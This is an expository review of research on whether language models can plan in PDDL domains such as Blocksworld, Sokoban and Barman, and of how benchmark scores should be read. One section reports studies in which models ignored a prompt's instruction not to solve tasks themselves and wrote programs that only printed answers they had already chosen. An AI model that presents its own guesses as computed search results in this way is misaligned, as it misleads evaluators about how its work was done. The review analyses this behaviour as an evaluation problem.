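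Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with random names in four domains, including Blocksworld, where its score rose from 21 to 28. With one attempt per task, that rise could be chance. But Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had found something similar in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*. Models asked to write planning programs sometimes did better when a fact such as "the dog is in the kitchen" became a string of meaningless symbols. Ordinary names may occasionally distract a model from the formal rules, though neither study establishes this.

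Without familiar names, the models also needed more reasoning, which the success rate does not measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks it solved, much as o1 had taken longer. With a tight limit on tokens or time, the success rate would probably have dropped further.

### Recognizing a domain without its names

Random names leave the rules themselves unchanged. A renamed Blocksworld still has two pairs of actions, and the actions in each pair reverse each other. It also has one fact that involves no objects (the hand is empty), and every action changes it. A model trained on many PDDL files could recognize this pattern and then use what it learned about Blocksworld.

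Corrêa and colleagues found evidence of this in the model's written reasoning, where it sometimes identified the original domain behind the random strings. Renaming therefore did not fully separate planning from memory. The model had to work out what the actions did before it could recognize the domain, but it could then have followed a method it remembered.

Recognizing the domains does not explain all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's successes, because the model also found valid plans in domains it did not identify in its working. Its 231 successes with random names must span at least six domains, since five domains contain only 225 tasks.

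A model's written working is an imperfect guide to whether it is relying on memory, since it might use a familiar pattern without naming it. Domains invented after a model's training would be a better test. The October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included two new domains, but tested only much weaker models.

### What the comparison with planners leaves out

The Corrêa study tests only one of the four domains in AgentBoard, Blocksworld. Gripper appears in every prompt as a solved example, and the study doesn't include Barman or Tyreworld. The total of 245 therefore doesn't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro can now solve long Barman tasks.

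In the 2025 version, LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per task, while Corrêa and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Running GPT-5 cost about $100 for the whole experiment, or roughly 14 cents per answer. That is affordable for a few hundred tasks, but LAMA can do the same job on an ordinary computer.

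Finally, any valid plan counted as a success, however long it was. For plan length, the most relevant evidence comes from Google DeepMind. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro specially built Blocksworld tasks whose optimal plan length follows from a formula. In one set, the model had to dig goal blocks out of separate towers and stack them. If c blocks cover the goal blocks and there are g goal blocks, the shortest plan has

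2c + 2(g − 1) actions.

Each covering block takes two actions to move out of the way. Each goal block except the bottom one, which is already on the table, takes two actions to put in place. With three goal blocks under four others each, the total is 2 × 12 + 2 × 2, or 28 actions.

The number of goal blocks rose from 4 to 220. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the shortest possible plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks, while LAMA struggled beyond about 25. But LAMA had only 60 seconds per task, compared with 30 minutes in the Corrêa study.

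The model solved about 58% of the tasks in this set and found a shortest plan for 21%, so only about a third of its valid plans were optimal. When each tower contained two goal blocks, it again solved about 58%, but only 10% optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The paper's own figures are therefore more mixed than its summary, which describes the model's plans as near-perfect in length. The model seems to have had a good routine for independent towers and a less efficient one for towers in which the goals interfered.

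Bohnet and colleagues also disguised the tasks more thoroughly, by turning the towers into a graph and the moves into changes to its links. This made the model less reliable but did not always lower the size of task it could solve. It still found optimal plans for some large tasks. In the set with separate towers, it began to fail at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150. In another set, which also made the towers taller and more numerous, the model solved larger tasks in the disguised version than in ordinary Blocksworld, but failed more often on the smaller ones.

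The paper also credits earlier models with valid plans for tasks of up to 477 blocks and 1,194 actions, but 477 blocks is the size of the largest task in the Corrêa study, and 1,194 actions is the length of a plan by LAMA. The language models did write several valid plans with more than 500 actions.

### Mystery Blocksworld in 2026

Newer models have also been tested on Mystery Blocksworld, PlanBench's original disguised version of Blocksworld. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, mainly study a system that calls a planner, but they also report results for language models alone. On 50 Mystery Blocksworld tasks, with three runs each, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97.0% and GPT-5.4 averaged 33.3%.

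This apparently very large difference between two recent models is hard to interpret because of how the answers were graded. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, compared each answer with a reference plan. It could have rejected a valid plan that differed from the reference, or accepted one with an impossible action. When La Malfa and colleagues had it grade the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the score varied by six percentage points.

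Gemini 3 Flash's 97.0% on Mystery Blocksworld may also reflect memory, because the tasks and the mapping from their disguised names to the original ones have been public for years. A model could have learned during training that "attack" means picking up a block. A test that used new random names and checked the plans with VAL would be much more informative.

Kambhampati's group does not seem to have published a direct reply to the Corrêa results. In 2024, however, it had already described o1 as an approximate reasoner and earlier models as approximate retrievers. Its remaining objections were that o1 was expensive and could not guarantee a correct plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results don't resolve either objection, but they make it much harder to attribute success in planning to familiar names alone.

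## When a planner or a program does the search

Results on renamed tasks reveal something about a language model's planning only if the model works out the plan itself. Many systems leave part of that work to other software. Suppose four systems each solve 90 of 100 Blocksworld tasks:

| System | What the language model writes | What finds the sequence of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct planning | A plan | The language model |
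| Translation | PDDL files | A classical planner |
| Program writing | A program for the whole domain, or a guide for a search | The program, or a planner that uses the guide |
| Validator loop | One plan after another until one passes | The language model, while a validator rejects bad plans |

A translator could score 90% with a model that cannot plan at all, as long as it describes the tasks accurately.

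### One task through the translation route

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a task that starts with five blocks in one tower, in the order b5, b3, b4, b2, b1 from top to bottom. The goal is to have b1 on b2, b4 on b1, and b3 on b5. When GPT-4 wrote a plan in English, its fourth move put b2 on b5, which already had b3 on it.

In the translation route, the model writes the task in PDDL instead. A correct version is:

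```
(:init (on-table b1) (on b2 b1) (on b4 b2) (on b3 b4)
       (on b5 b3) (clear b5) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on b1 b2) (on b4 b1) (on b3 b5)))
```

Given a correct file, the planner returned a 12-action plan. This is the shortest possible, because b4 has to move twice and the other blocks once each. But the translation can go wrong in several ways.

In its first attempt, GPT-4 left out that b1 is on the table and wrote "empty" instead of "arm-empty". Even with the name corrected, the task has no solution, because the hand can pick up b1 only from the table and the file doesn't place it there. The same omission would have been harmless if b1 could have stayed at the bottom.

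When the model also writes the domain file, it may include a **wrong precondition**. For example, it might omit the rule that a block must be clear before the hand picks it up. The planner can then pull b1 out from under b2 and reach the goal in ten actions, with b1 on b2 and b2 still on b1. A validator using the original rules would reject this plan at the seventh action.

If the model writes the goal as `(on b5 b3)` instead of `(on b3 b5)`, the problem file is still well formed, but the planner solves the wrong task. A validator that reads the same file will accept the plan. The planner ensures only that the plan fits the file, so someone has to check the plan against the original task.

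### LLM+P in 2023

LLM+P brought Barman and Tyreworld into language-model tests a year before AgentBoard. Liu and colleagues used seven domains with 20 tasks each. GPT-4 received each task in English, with one example translation from the same domain. People supplied the domain files, and the planner Fast Downward had 200 seconds per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in the four domains that AgentBoard later used.

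| Domain | GPT-4 alone, any valid plan | LLM+P, any valid plan | LLM+P, shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Blocksworld | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Gripper | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| Tyreworld | 15 | 90 | 10 |

GPT-4 on its own failed in Barman because it reused shot glasses without cleaning them. With LLM+P, it only had to describe the glasses, and the planner tracked which were clean. The difference between 100% and 20% in Barman comes entirely from the planner, which could find a plan for every file but rarely had time to find a shortest one.

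The example translation was essential. Without it, LLM+P solved no tasks in any domain.

### When the model writes all the PDDL

Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, removed most of this help and had models write both the domain file and the task file without an example. They used 100 tasks in each of four domains and checked the plans against the original rules with VAL.

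In Blocksworld, GPT-4o's files led to correct plans for 60 tasks, compared with 33 when it wrote the plans directly. In Barman, where LLM+P had found a plan for every task, all the models scored close to zero. The models now had to write the preconditions and effects of all twelve actions.

Renaming did not make GPT-4o's translations worse. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4o solved 70 tasks by translating them into PDDL for a planner to solve, and none by planning directly. Copying the rules for "attack" into PDDL doesn't require knowing what the action does, so if a system includes a planner, a high score on renamed tasks isn't evidence that the model can plan.

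These results come from descriptions that list every precondition and effect, almost like PDDL in English. Huang and Zhang also wrote more natural descriptions, which say, for instance, that the arm can move only the top block of a stack. All the models did worse on these. They often left out of the file the fact that the top block is clear, which a person would understand from the description.

Other errors were in the rules. GPT-4o sometimes left out the effect that unstacking a block makes the one below it clear, so the planner could never move the lower block. Some open-weight models wrote "preconditions" instead of "precondition", so the planner could not read the file.

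More recent systems let the model correct its PDDL files. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent tools to edit PDDL, check its syntax and run Fast Downward. The agent could also ask a critic, a separate call to the same language model, to compare the plan with the English description. The agent had up to 50 rounds per task. A simulator with the correct rules then tested the final plan.

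The test had 106 tasks from four domains, with descriptions that left out the preconditions and effects. All the systems in the table used DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| System | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Wrong plan | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| PDDLCoder without the critic | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| NL2Plan, an earlier translation system | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
| Direct planning with chain of thought | – | – | 27 | 79 |

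PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of the tasks, but without the critic it solved fewer than the model did by planning directly. Most of the additional failures were wrong plans. In one domain, where a robot moves rings between pegs, the generated rules often let it take a ring from underneath another. The planner could not detect this mistake because it was using those rules. The system therefore still relied on the language model's ability to judge a plan.

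### Larger tasks and shorter descriptions

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, compared translating tasks for a planner with planning directly, on Blocksworld tasks with 5 to 100 blocks. By 30 blocks, all three models they tested solved 20% or less when planning directly, although stronger models have written valid plans for much larger tasks without tools. When translating, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% at every size. Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model, fell to 30% at 100 blocks, but translating one sentence at a time brought it back to 100%.

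The planner ran out of time on large tasks, so Jiang and colleagues based these translation scores on whether each translation matched the reference file. A translation could therefore count as successful even if the planner found no plan for a user to carry out.

Most benchmark descriptions also make translation easy because each phrase corresponds to a line of PDDL. Jiang and colleagues wrote compact descriptions as well. One puts every even-numbered block from a set of 10,000 in a single stack, which a translator has to turn into thousands of separate facts. In a domain about serving sandwiches to children, Gemini 3 Flash correctly translated 80% of the tasks with 300 children but could not complete those with 1,000.

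They solved this by having the model write a short Python program that generates the PDDL. With this method, the two stronger models scored 100% throughout the main test, which went up to 100 blocks or children. The program makes the task easier to describe, but the planner still has to find the actions, which is no easier than before.

### Translators that solve the task themselves

A translator is supposed to leave the search to the planner, but reasoning models often solve the problem while writing the file. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,000 answers from three open-weight models on tasks that included Blocksworld, logic puzzles and two kinds of scheduling. The models wrote either Python programs or input for a solver, such as PDDL.

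In 85% of the answers, the model tried out possible solutions in its reasoning, even though the prompt told it not to. This took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. When models wrote PDDL for Blocksworld, they did this in only 51% of answers, and it made up about 4% of the text, perhaps partly because the prompt for those tasks already included a correct task file.

Usually the program then computed the answer again, so the extra work was merely wasteful. But 9% of the programs that ran took at least part of the answer from the model's working, and some only printed a schedule the model had already chosen. All 26 programs that printed a correct answer from the model passed the test without searching. When the model's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, while 32% of the 84 that searched independently were.

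A success rate alone cannot reveal this shortcut. In the scheduling tasks, Amonkar and colleagues prevented it by replacing names and times with placeholders and supplying the real values only when the program ran. This cut the tokens used for solving by 97% without lowering accuracy. They did not try it in Blocksworld, where the details would be harder to hide because the arrangement of the blocks is the problem.

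### Programs and search guides

A model can also write one program that solves every task in a domain. In two-room Gripper, the program only has to repeat the usual two-ball routine. This works for 20 balls or 2,000, without any search or further calls to the model.

In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2023), Silver, Dan and colleagues had GPT-4 write such programs for seven domains. They ran each program on a few training tasks and sent any errors back to the model to correct. These corrections were very important, and two training tasks were often enough to produce a program that worked on new ones. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) improved the method by correcting a plain outline of the program before the model wrote the code, and by choosing the best of several programs.

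If one program solves 100 tasks, those successes are not 100 independent demonstrations of the model's ability. The model had to find the right method only once, and a single bug could have made every task fail. The number of domains is therefore a better sample size than the number of tasks.

A model leaves more of the work to a planner when it only writes a heuristic to guide the planner's search. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had models write Python functions that estimate the distance to the goal. They generated 25 functions per domain, kept the one that did best on 99 training tasks, and used it in a simple planner.

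The planner solved 66 of 90 new Blocksworld tasks with DeepSeek R1's function and 24 with FF's standard estimate. Across eight domains, it solved 373 of 720 tasks with R1's function and 243 with FF's estimate, although R1's function did worse in Floortile and Sokoban. The training tasks had at most 29 blocks, while the largest test task had 488.

Every plan was valid because the planner applied the real PDDL rules. A poor estimate could slow the search but not produce an illegal action. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) extends the idea to finding shortest plans. The model writes programs that choose how to simplify a task. The resulting estimates never exceed the true distance to the goal, so the planner can still guarantee a shortest plan.

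### Sending failed plans back

In a validator loop, the model proposes the actions itself. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a general version called LLM-Modulo. The model writes a plan, one or more checkers examine it, and the model tries again if they find a mistake. The feedback can be a bare rejection, one error or a full list of errors. A checker can also suggest part of a plan, and then it does some of the planning.

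In an early example, GPT-4 retried its plans using error messages from the validator VAL. Kambhampati and colleagues report 82% success for these retries in Blocksworld, but only on tasks that GPT-4 had already failed, so the figure isn't comparable with a success rate over all tasks. The retries helped much less when names were misleading, because the model still had to propose a good plan before the validator could recognize it.

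Retrying until a validator accepts a plan can produce a high score, even though the validator supplies no actions. A model that writes a valid plan only 10% of the time has a 79% chance of producing at least one in 15 independent attempts.

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) emphasize in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* that a system with this loop and a complete set of reliable checkers never returns a wrong plan. It may return no plan, though, so its success rate can still be low.

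### Should a test allow tools?

The main argument for allowing tools is that deployed agents have them, and someone who needs a delivery schedule cares whether the whole system produces a good one. Liu and colleagues compare a planner to a calculator, arguing that there is little reason to train a model to do what an existing program already does reliably. Kambhampati and colleagues add that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude cheaper on tasks it can handle.

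The case for forbidding tools is that the score then depends on the model's own work. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) warns against crediting a model with reasoning when an external checker has to decide which of its guesses are right. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) notes that feedback systems take considerable effort to design and run. Many everyday problems also have no PDDL file or validator.

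Neither rule is right for every test, but a claim about the model itself needs a result without tools. The most informative design tests the same model with and without them. La Malfa and colleagues did this with a system that writes PDDL, runs a planner and has up to four rounds to produce and repair its files. On Mystery Blocksworld, the system raised GPT-5.4's score from 33.3% to 100%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% with or without it. On long Sokoban corridors, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 78% to 20%. Adding a planner can therefore hurt performance when a model is better at solving the task directly than at describing it in PDDL.

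### What a report should disclose

To interpret a success rate, readers need to know:

- **What the model received**, including any PDDL files, examples or advice about strategy. A single example translation raised LLM+P's score in Blocksworld from 0% to 90%.
- **Which programs it could run**, with their settings and time limits. This includes code the model wrote, since an agent that can run Python could write its own planner.
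- **How many attempts it had**, and what the feedback revealed after each one.
- **How the researchers chose the final program or guide**, if the model wrote several, and which tasks they used to choose it.
- **What counted as success**: a valid plan under the original rules, a match with a reference file or another language model's approval.
- **How the failures divided** between invalid files, missing plans and wrong plans.
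- **What the whole system used.** Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues record tokens and cost alongside success for this reason. PDDLCoder read about 70 times as many tokens per task as direct planning and wrote more than four times as many.
- **How the same model did without the tools.** With the planner, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash look equally good on Mystery Blocksworld, but only GPT-5.4 needed it.

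## Does a high score show that an agent can plan?

Suppose an agent with no planner or other tools solves 90% of a set of new planning tasks. The argument from that score to a general ability to plan has four steps:

1. The score counts valid plans.
2. To produce valid plans for new tasks, an agent has to keep track of the state and look ahead.
3. The same ability serves other long tasks, such as writing software or shopping online.
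4. So an agent with a high score has a general ability to plan.

Each step is harder to defend than the one before.

### What the score counts

The score counts valid plans in any test that checks answers with VAL against the original rules. It also does so in AgentBoard, where a forbidden action changes nothing. If an agent succeeds there, its accepted actions form a valid plan.

Not every high published score shows that an agent can plan. Some studies let another language model judge the answers, and some check plans against rules that the tested model wrote. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate English tasks into PDDL for a planner. It succeeded on 70.8% of tasks, but on only 66.3% when the PDDL also had to be faithful to the original task.

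A high overall score can also hide poor results in some domains. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, including all 45 in Spanner but only 15 of 45 in Sokoban.

### A recipe for Blocksworld

The familiar recipe of putting every block on the table and then building upwards solves every Blocksworld task, including new ones. An agent that follows it needs no foresight and never has to compare two possible plans.

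Let i be the number of blocks that start on top of another block, and g the number that the goal places on top of another block. The recipe takes two actions for each, so the plan has

2(i + g) actions.

The Sussman anomaly is easy for an agent that follows the recipe. One block starts on another and the goal requires stacking two, so the recipe takes six actions, the same as the shortest plan.

Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it typically unstacked everything and built from scratch, even when parts of the starting towers were useful.

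The recipe also makes it easier to keep track of the state. Halfway through, every block is on the table whatever the starting arrangement, so the agent can work out the first half of the plan from the starting facts and the second half from the goal. A PDDL file can list those facts in any order, so the agent still has to put them in the right order and remember which ones it has dealt with.

Following the recipe without a mistake is hard on long tasks. Suppose 100 blocks stand in ten towers and must be rearranged into ten different towers. Then i and g are both 90, and the recipe takes 360 actions. An agent that gets each action right 99% of the time, and can't repair mistakes, would finish 2.7% of such tasks. At 99.9% it would finish 70%.

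A long valid plan is strong evidence that an agent tracked the state of the problem accurately, even if it followed a simple routine. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 actions in Miconic, the lift domain. This is weaker evidence that it planned ahead, because a simple routine can solve Miconic.

Evaluators can partly check whether an agent followed the Blocksworld recipe by comparing its plan's length with 2(i + g), where i and g are the numbers of blocks resting on other blocks at the start and in the goal. For the five-block tower that Liu, Jiang and colleagues used for LLM+P, i is four and g is three, so the recipe takes 14 actions. The shortest plan takes 12. An agent that finds the shorter plan must have used something better than the full recipe, but that could be just a slightly better rule.

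Domains without an easy recipe are more informative tests. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 Sokoban tasks, while Scorpion Maidu, the planner with the highest total, solved 22. Half of Gemini's 245 successes came from Blocksworld, Spanner and Childsnack. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats.

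### Does planning mean search?

If planning means search, or comparing possible sequences of actions before choosing one, then an agent that follows the Blocksworld recipe is not planning. The best reason to accept this definition is that search still works when nobody has a recipe. The definition's drawback is that no success rate could establish that an agent plans, because a finished plan doesn't show how the agent found it.

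The definition would also exclude work that planning researchers consider part of their field. Generalized planning looks for one strategy that solves every task in a domain. Such a strategy can be difficult to find even if it is easy to follow. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, the prompt includes the statement that there is "a simple strategy for solving all tasks in this domain without using search".

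A broader definition of planning includes any method that reliably produces valid plans. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026), for example, coding agents wrote programs to control simulated robots in 28 environments, 16 of which had a planning program for comparison. The agent running GPT-6 Astra beat the planning program in 15 of those 16, partly by exploiting regularities in each environment that reduced the number of decisions to consider.

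The broader definition suits a test score better because the score measures results. But under this definition, an agent's ability to plan is specific to the domains tested. A program that exploits a regularity in one environment may be useless in another, so a high score in Blocksworld and Gripper shows only that the agent has good methods for those two domains.

Working out a method from unfamiliar rules would be more impressive, and there is some evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all names with random strings, the model never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner in its reasoning, yet it solved 134 tasks in these four domains, compared with 141 under the ordinary names. It may still have recognized a familiar kind of problem, such as delivering things, without naming the domain.

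### ACPBench Hard: testing the parts separately

Another way to find out what a score shows is to test the skills that planning seems to require. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests them with eight kinds of question in 13 domains, with ten questions of each kind per domain, or 1,040 in total. The model has to produce each answer itself, whereas the earlier ACPBench used yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

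In one question, a ferry is at location l0 with car c2 on board, and the only other location is l1. The model has to list every action possible now. The correct list contains two actions, unloading c2 and sailing to l1, and the model scores zero if it omits either one or adds another.

Programs check all the answers, and for some questions they have to run a planner. For example, if a question asks for a fact that can never become true, the planner searches for a plan that would make the model's answer true.

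The 2026 version tested 15 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them.

| What the model has to do | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | GPT OSS 120B | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every action that is possible now | 25 | 5 | 0 | 44 |
| List everything that an action changes | 78 | 77 | 79 | 89 |
| Name a fact that can never become true | 32 | 24 | 68 | 66 |
| Name an action that can never become possible | 1 | 1 | 13 | 12 |
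| Find the first impossible action in a sequence | 62 | 53 | 70 | 26 |
| Remove one or two unnecessary actions from a plan | 54 | 52 | 5 | 46 |
| Name a fact that every plan has to make true | 29 | 20 | 49 | 56 |
| Choose an action that brings the goal closer | 55 | 36 | 78 | 80 |

In Kokel and colleagues' results, GPT OSS 120B never listed all the possible actions correctly, but 78% of the time it chose an action that was possible and brought the goal closer. A model that couldn't tell which actions were possible would rarely do that, which casts doubt on their conclusion that the models "do not possess even the most basic capability" of identifying possible actions.

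The strict scoring explains part of the difference. If eight actions are possible and a model classifies each correctly 90% of the time, it will get the whole list right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). To write a plan, the model needs only one useful action at each step. When o1-preview was asked for the first impossible action, 86% of its wrong answers were off by one position. If these had counted as correct, its score would have been about 90% instead of 26%.

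Some questions also test knowledge that an agent doesn't need for planning. For the question about actions that can never become possible, one correct answer is to sail the ferry from l0 to l0. An agent can deliver every car without considering this.

DeepSeek R1 is the only model in both ACPBench Hard and the study by Corrêa and colleagues. In ACPBench Hard, it listed the possible actions correctly in 5% of cases, but in the other study it wrote valid plans for 157 of 360 tasks, many of them long. ACPBench Hard limited most models to 1,000 tokens per answer, which is very little for a reasoning model. R1 may often have run out of tokens, since it did worse than DeepSeek V3, a non-reasoning model, on six of the eight kinds of question.

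The token limit can't explain every low score, though, because GPT OSS 120B had 4,000 tokens and still scored zero on listing the possible actions. Kokel and colleagues did not test GPT-5 or any Gemini model, so it is unknown whether the models that write the longest plans have the same gaps.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave the questions to newer open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. They then used a method from educational testing to work out how many separate abilities would best explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from two abilities, with

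chance of a correct answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's demands on each, and σ turns each difference into a probability. Because the probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on one part and a 10% chance on the other has a 9% chance overall.

Huang and colleagues interpret their results as reflecting two abilities. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability to work out which actions are possible and what they change, but the ability to survey everything that could or could not happen hardly improved. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B found the first impossible action 93.1% of the time but named an action that could never become possible only 6.9% of the time.

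Giving this model a complete list of reachable facts raised its score on naming impossible facts from 56.9% to 70.0%. This supports the interpretation that the model scored poorly because it couldn't survey the possibilities. But its score on impossible actions rose only from 6.9% to 10.0%, so that inability can't fully explain the low score on actions.

If there are two such abilities, a model could write valid Blocksworld plans and still be poor at surveying possibilities, because following the recipe depends almost entirely on knowing what each action does. That would fit both sets of results, but it remains a hypothesis because Huang and colleagues did not ask the models to write plans or test the leading proprietary models.

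### Does the ability carry over?

The best evidence for a general ability would be success in one domain that predicts success in a very different one. Training experiments address the related question of whether practice in one domain improves results in another.

In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on solved tasks from ten planning domains. The model then wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new tasks from these domains, and for 90% of those in Blocksworld. It solved none of the 500 tasks from two other domains. Most of its actions on these tasks satisfied their preconditions, but the plans looped or wandered.

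So a model can have a high Blocksworld score and no useful planning ability in an unfamiliar domain. The model that Belcamino and colleagues trained was fragile even within Blocksworld. When they trained it on plans without time stamps and brackets, it scored 4% there, even though they restored the usual format before checking its answers. They caution that larger models or more training domains might improve transfer. Solving tasks in eight domains is stronger evidence that a general-purpose model can plan.

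Two other studies trained models on Sokoban and then tested them on other tasks. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), which presents a collection of game-based tests, trained Qwen2.5-7B, and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B. Arrows in the table show the change in score from before to after training, with both scores in percent.

| Test | *lmgame-Bench* | Liu, Guan and colleagues |
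|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 11.3 → 24.2 | 12.5 → 48.5 |
| Blocksworld, text version | 64.7 → 64.1 | – |
| Blocksworld, 1D version | 17.9 → 32.7 | – |
| Blocksworld, 2D version | 9.0 → 29.5 | – |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 7.0 → 19.1 | 34.4 → 15.0 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | – | 25.8 → 20.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.5 → 89.0 | – |
| Database queries (BIRD) | 25.0 → 17.5 | – |

Qwen improved a lot on two versions of Blocksworld but not on the text version. The puzzle's logic is the same in all three, so Qwen may have become better at reading spatial layouts rather than at planning.

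The WebShop results conflict, perhaps because the models had different starting points. Llama had already been trained on WebShop, which raised its score to 34.4%, and the Sokoban training may have undone some of that gain. Adding irrelevant details to the Sokoban descriptions made the drop smaller, but the WebShop score still fell to 24.8%.

Transfer between similar tasks is easier to find. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents trained on text-adventure tasks with few objects improved by 48% on tasks with more objects, the same amount as agents trained on the larger tasks.

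*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training the model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks and testing it on six outside benchmarks. It attributes the gains to the model learning "a way of finishing work", since the model already had most of the relevant knowledge. This habit would hardly affect a score on AgentBoard's planning tasks, because a run there ends automatically once the goal conditions hold.

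Zhang and colleagues report that their model, trained on PlanBench domains, solved 48% of trip-planning tasks, compared with 8% for GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting. They do not give the model's score before training, so the effect of the training is unknown. The system also used a planner to search for plans.

Comparing scores across models is a more direct approach. In *lmgame-Bench*, models that did well in Sokoban also tended to do well on mathematics and coding benchmarks. A formula based on scores for language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding had a correlation of 0.93 with the Sokoban ranking. The formula has six adjustable numbers and there were only eight models, so this correlation may overstate the relationship.

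Of the eight models, all five reasoning models solved some Sokoban levels, while the three without long reasoning solved none. Much of the correlation could therefore come from the difference between reasoning models and others. A better test would compare models of similar general strength to see whether those with higher planning scores also complete more long tasks in software or on the web.

### What these worlds leave out

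Even if planning ability carried over perfectly, most other long tasks would also require abilities that these domains do not test. Classical planning assumes that there are no uncertain outcomes, hidden facts or other agents, and these tests also keep the goal fixed throughout a run. Blocksworld and Gripper also have no irreversible errors. A high score provides no evidence about how an agent would handle these difficulties.

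*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests some of these difficulties with 327 retail tasks, such as finding out the status of a refund. Despite the name, these are not PDDL tasks. The agent has to search a library of 1,665 software tools for the ones it needs, and a typical task takes about 25 turns. In the harder conditions, some useful tools are replaced by ones that report an error, return a meaningless value or do something slightly different, but at least one route to the answer always remains.

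GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of tasks when no tools were blocked. Its score fell to around 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest. Part of the last drop probably comes from the extra steps rather than from having to change plans. Agents had particular trouble when a tool failed without reporting an error.

A Blocksworld score could not have predicted this weakness, because in Blocksworld a permitted action always works. A high score therefore supports only the claim that the agent can reliably produce valid plans when given complete and correct rules, in the kinds of domain and at the lengths tested.

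### What a low score shows

A low score doesn't prove that an agent can't plan. An agent can also fail because of the interface, the prompt, the limits on its answer or the age of its model. These failures are easy to mistake for an inability to plan because a valid plan requires every step to be right.

The interface made a large difference in *lmgame-Bench*. On Sokoban, o4-mini averaged 1.3 when it had to read the board from an image and 5.3 when it was given a text table of coordinates. A memory of earlier moves made no difference. Its low score therefore came largely from misreading the board. GPT-4o scored zero even with both the table and the memory, so the image was not its only problem.

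Wording has a smaller effect. In ACPBench Hard, DeepSeek V3 averaged 39% when it read the tasks in English and 47% when it also received the PDDL. A prompt that suits one model may not suit another. When Huang and colleagues explicitly asked for the kind of reasoning needed to survey the possibilities, scores on the questions that require it rose for most Qwen models but fell for all three Gemma 4 models.

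Reasoning settings can affect a model's score, as can the limit on output. In tests by La Malfa and colleagues, GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% across four sets of PlanBench tasks without a planner, while GPT-5.4 scored only 33.3% on one of those sets, Mystery Blocksworld. It would be surprising if the newer and larger model were so much worse at planning. A possible explanation is that the models reasoned for different lengths of time before answering, and running GPT-5.4 at several reasoning settings would test this.

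A model may contain information that it fails to use in its answer. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own judgments. This suggests that the internal activity contained some relevant information, although the classifier may have learned part of the task from its training examples.

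Finally, conclusions about what language models can't do have become outdated quickly, so a low score from 2024 is evidence only about models from that year. On the ordinary tasks in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August.

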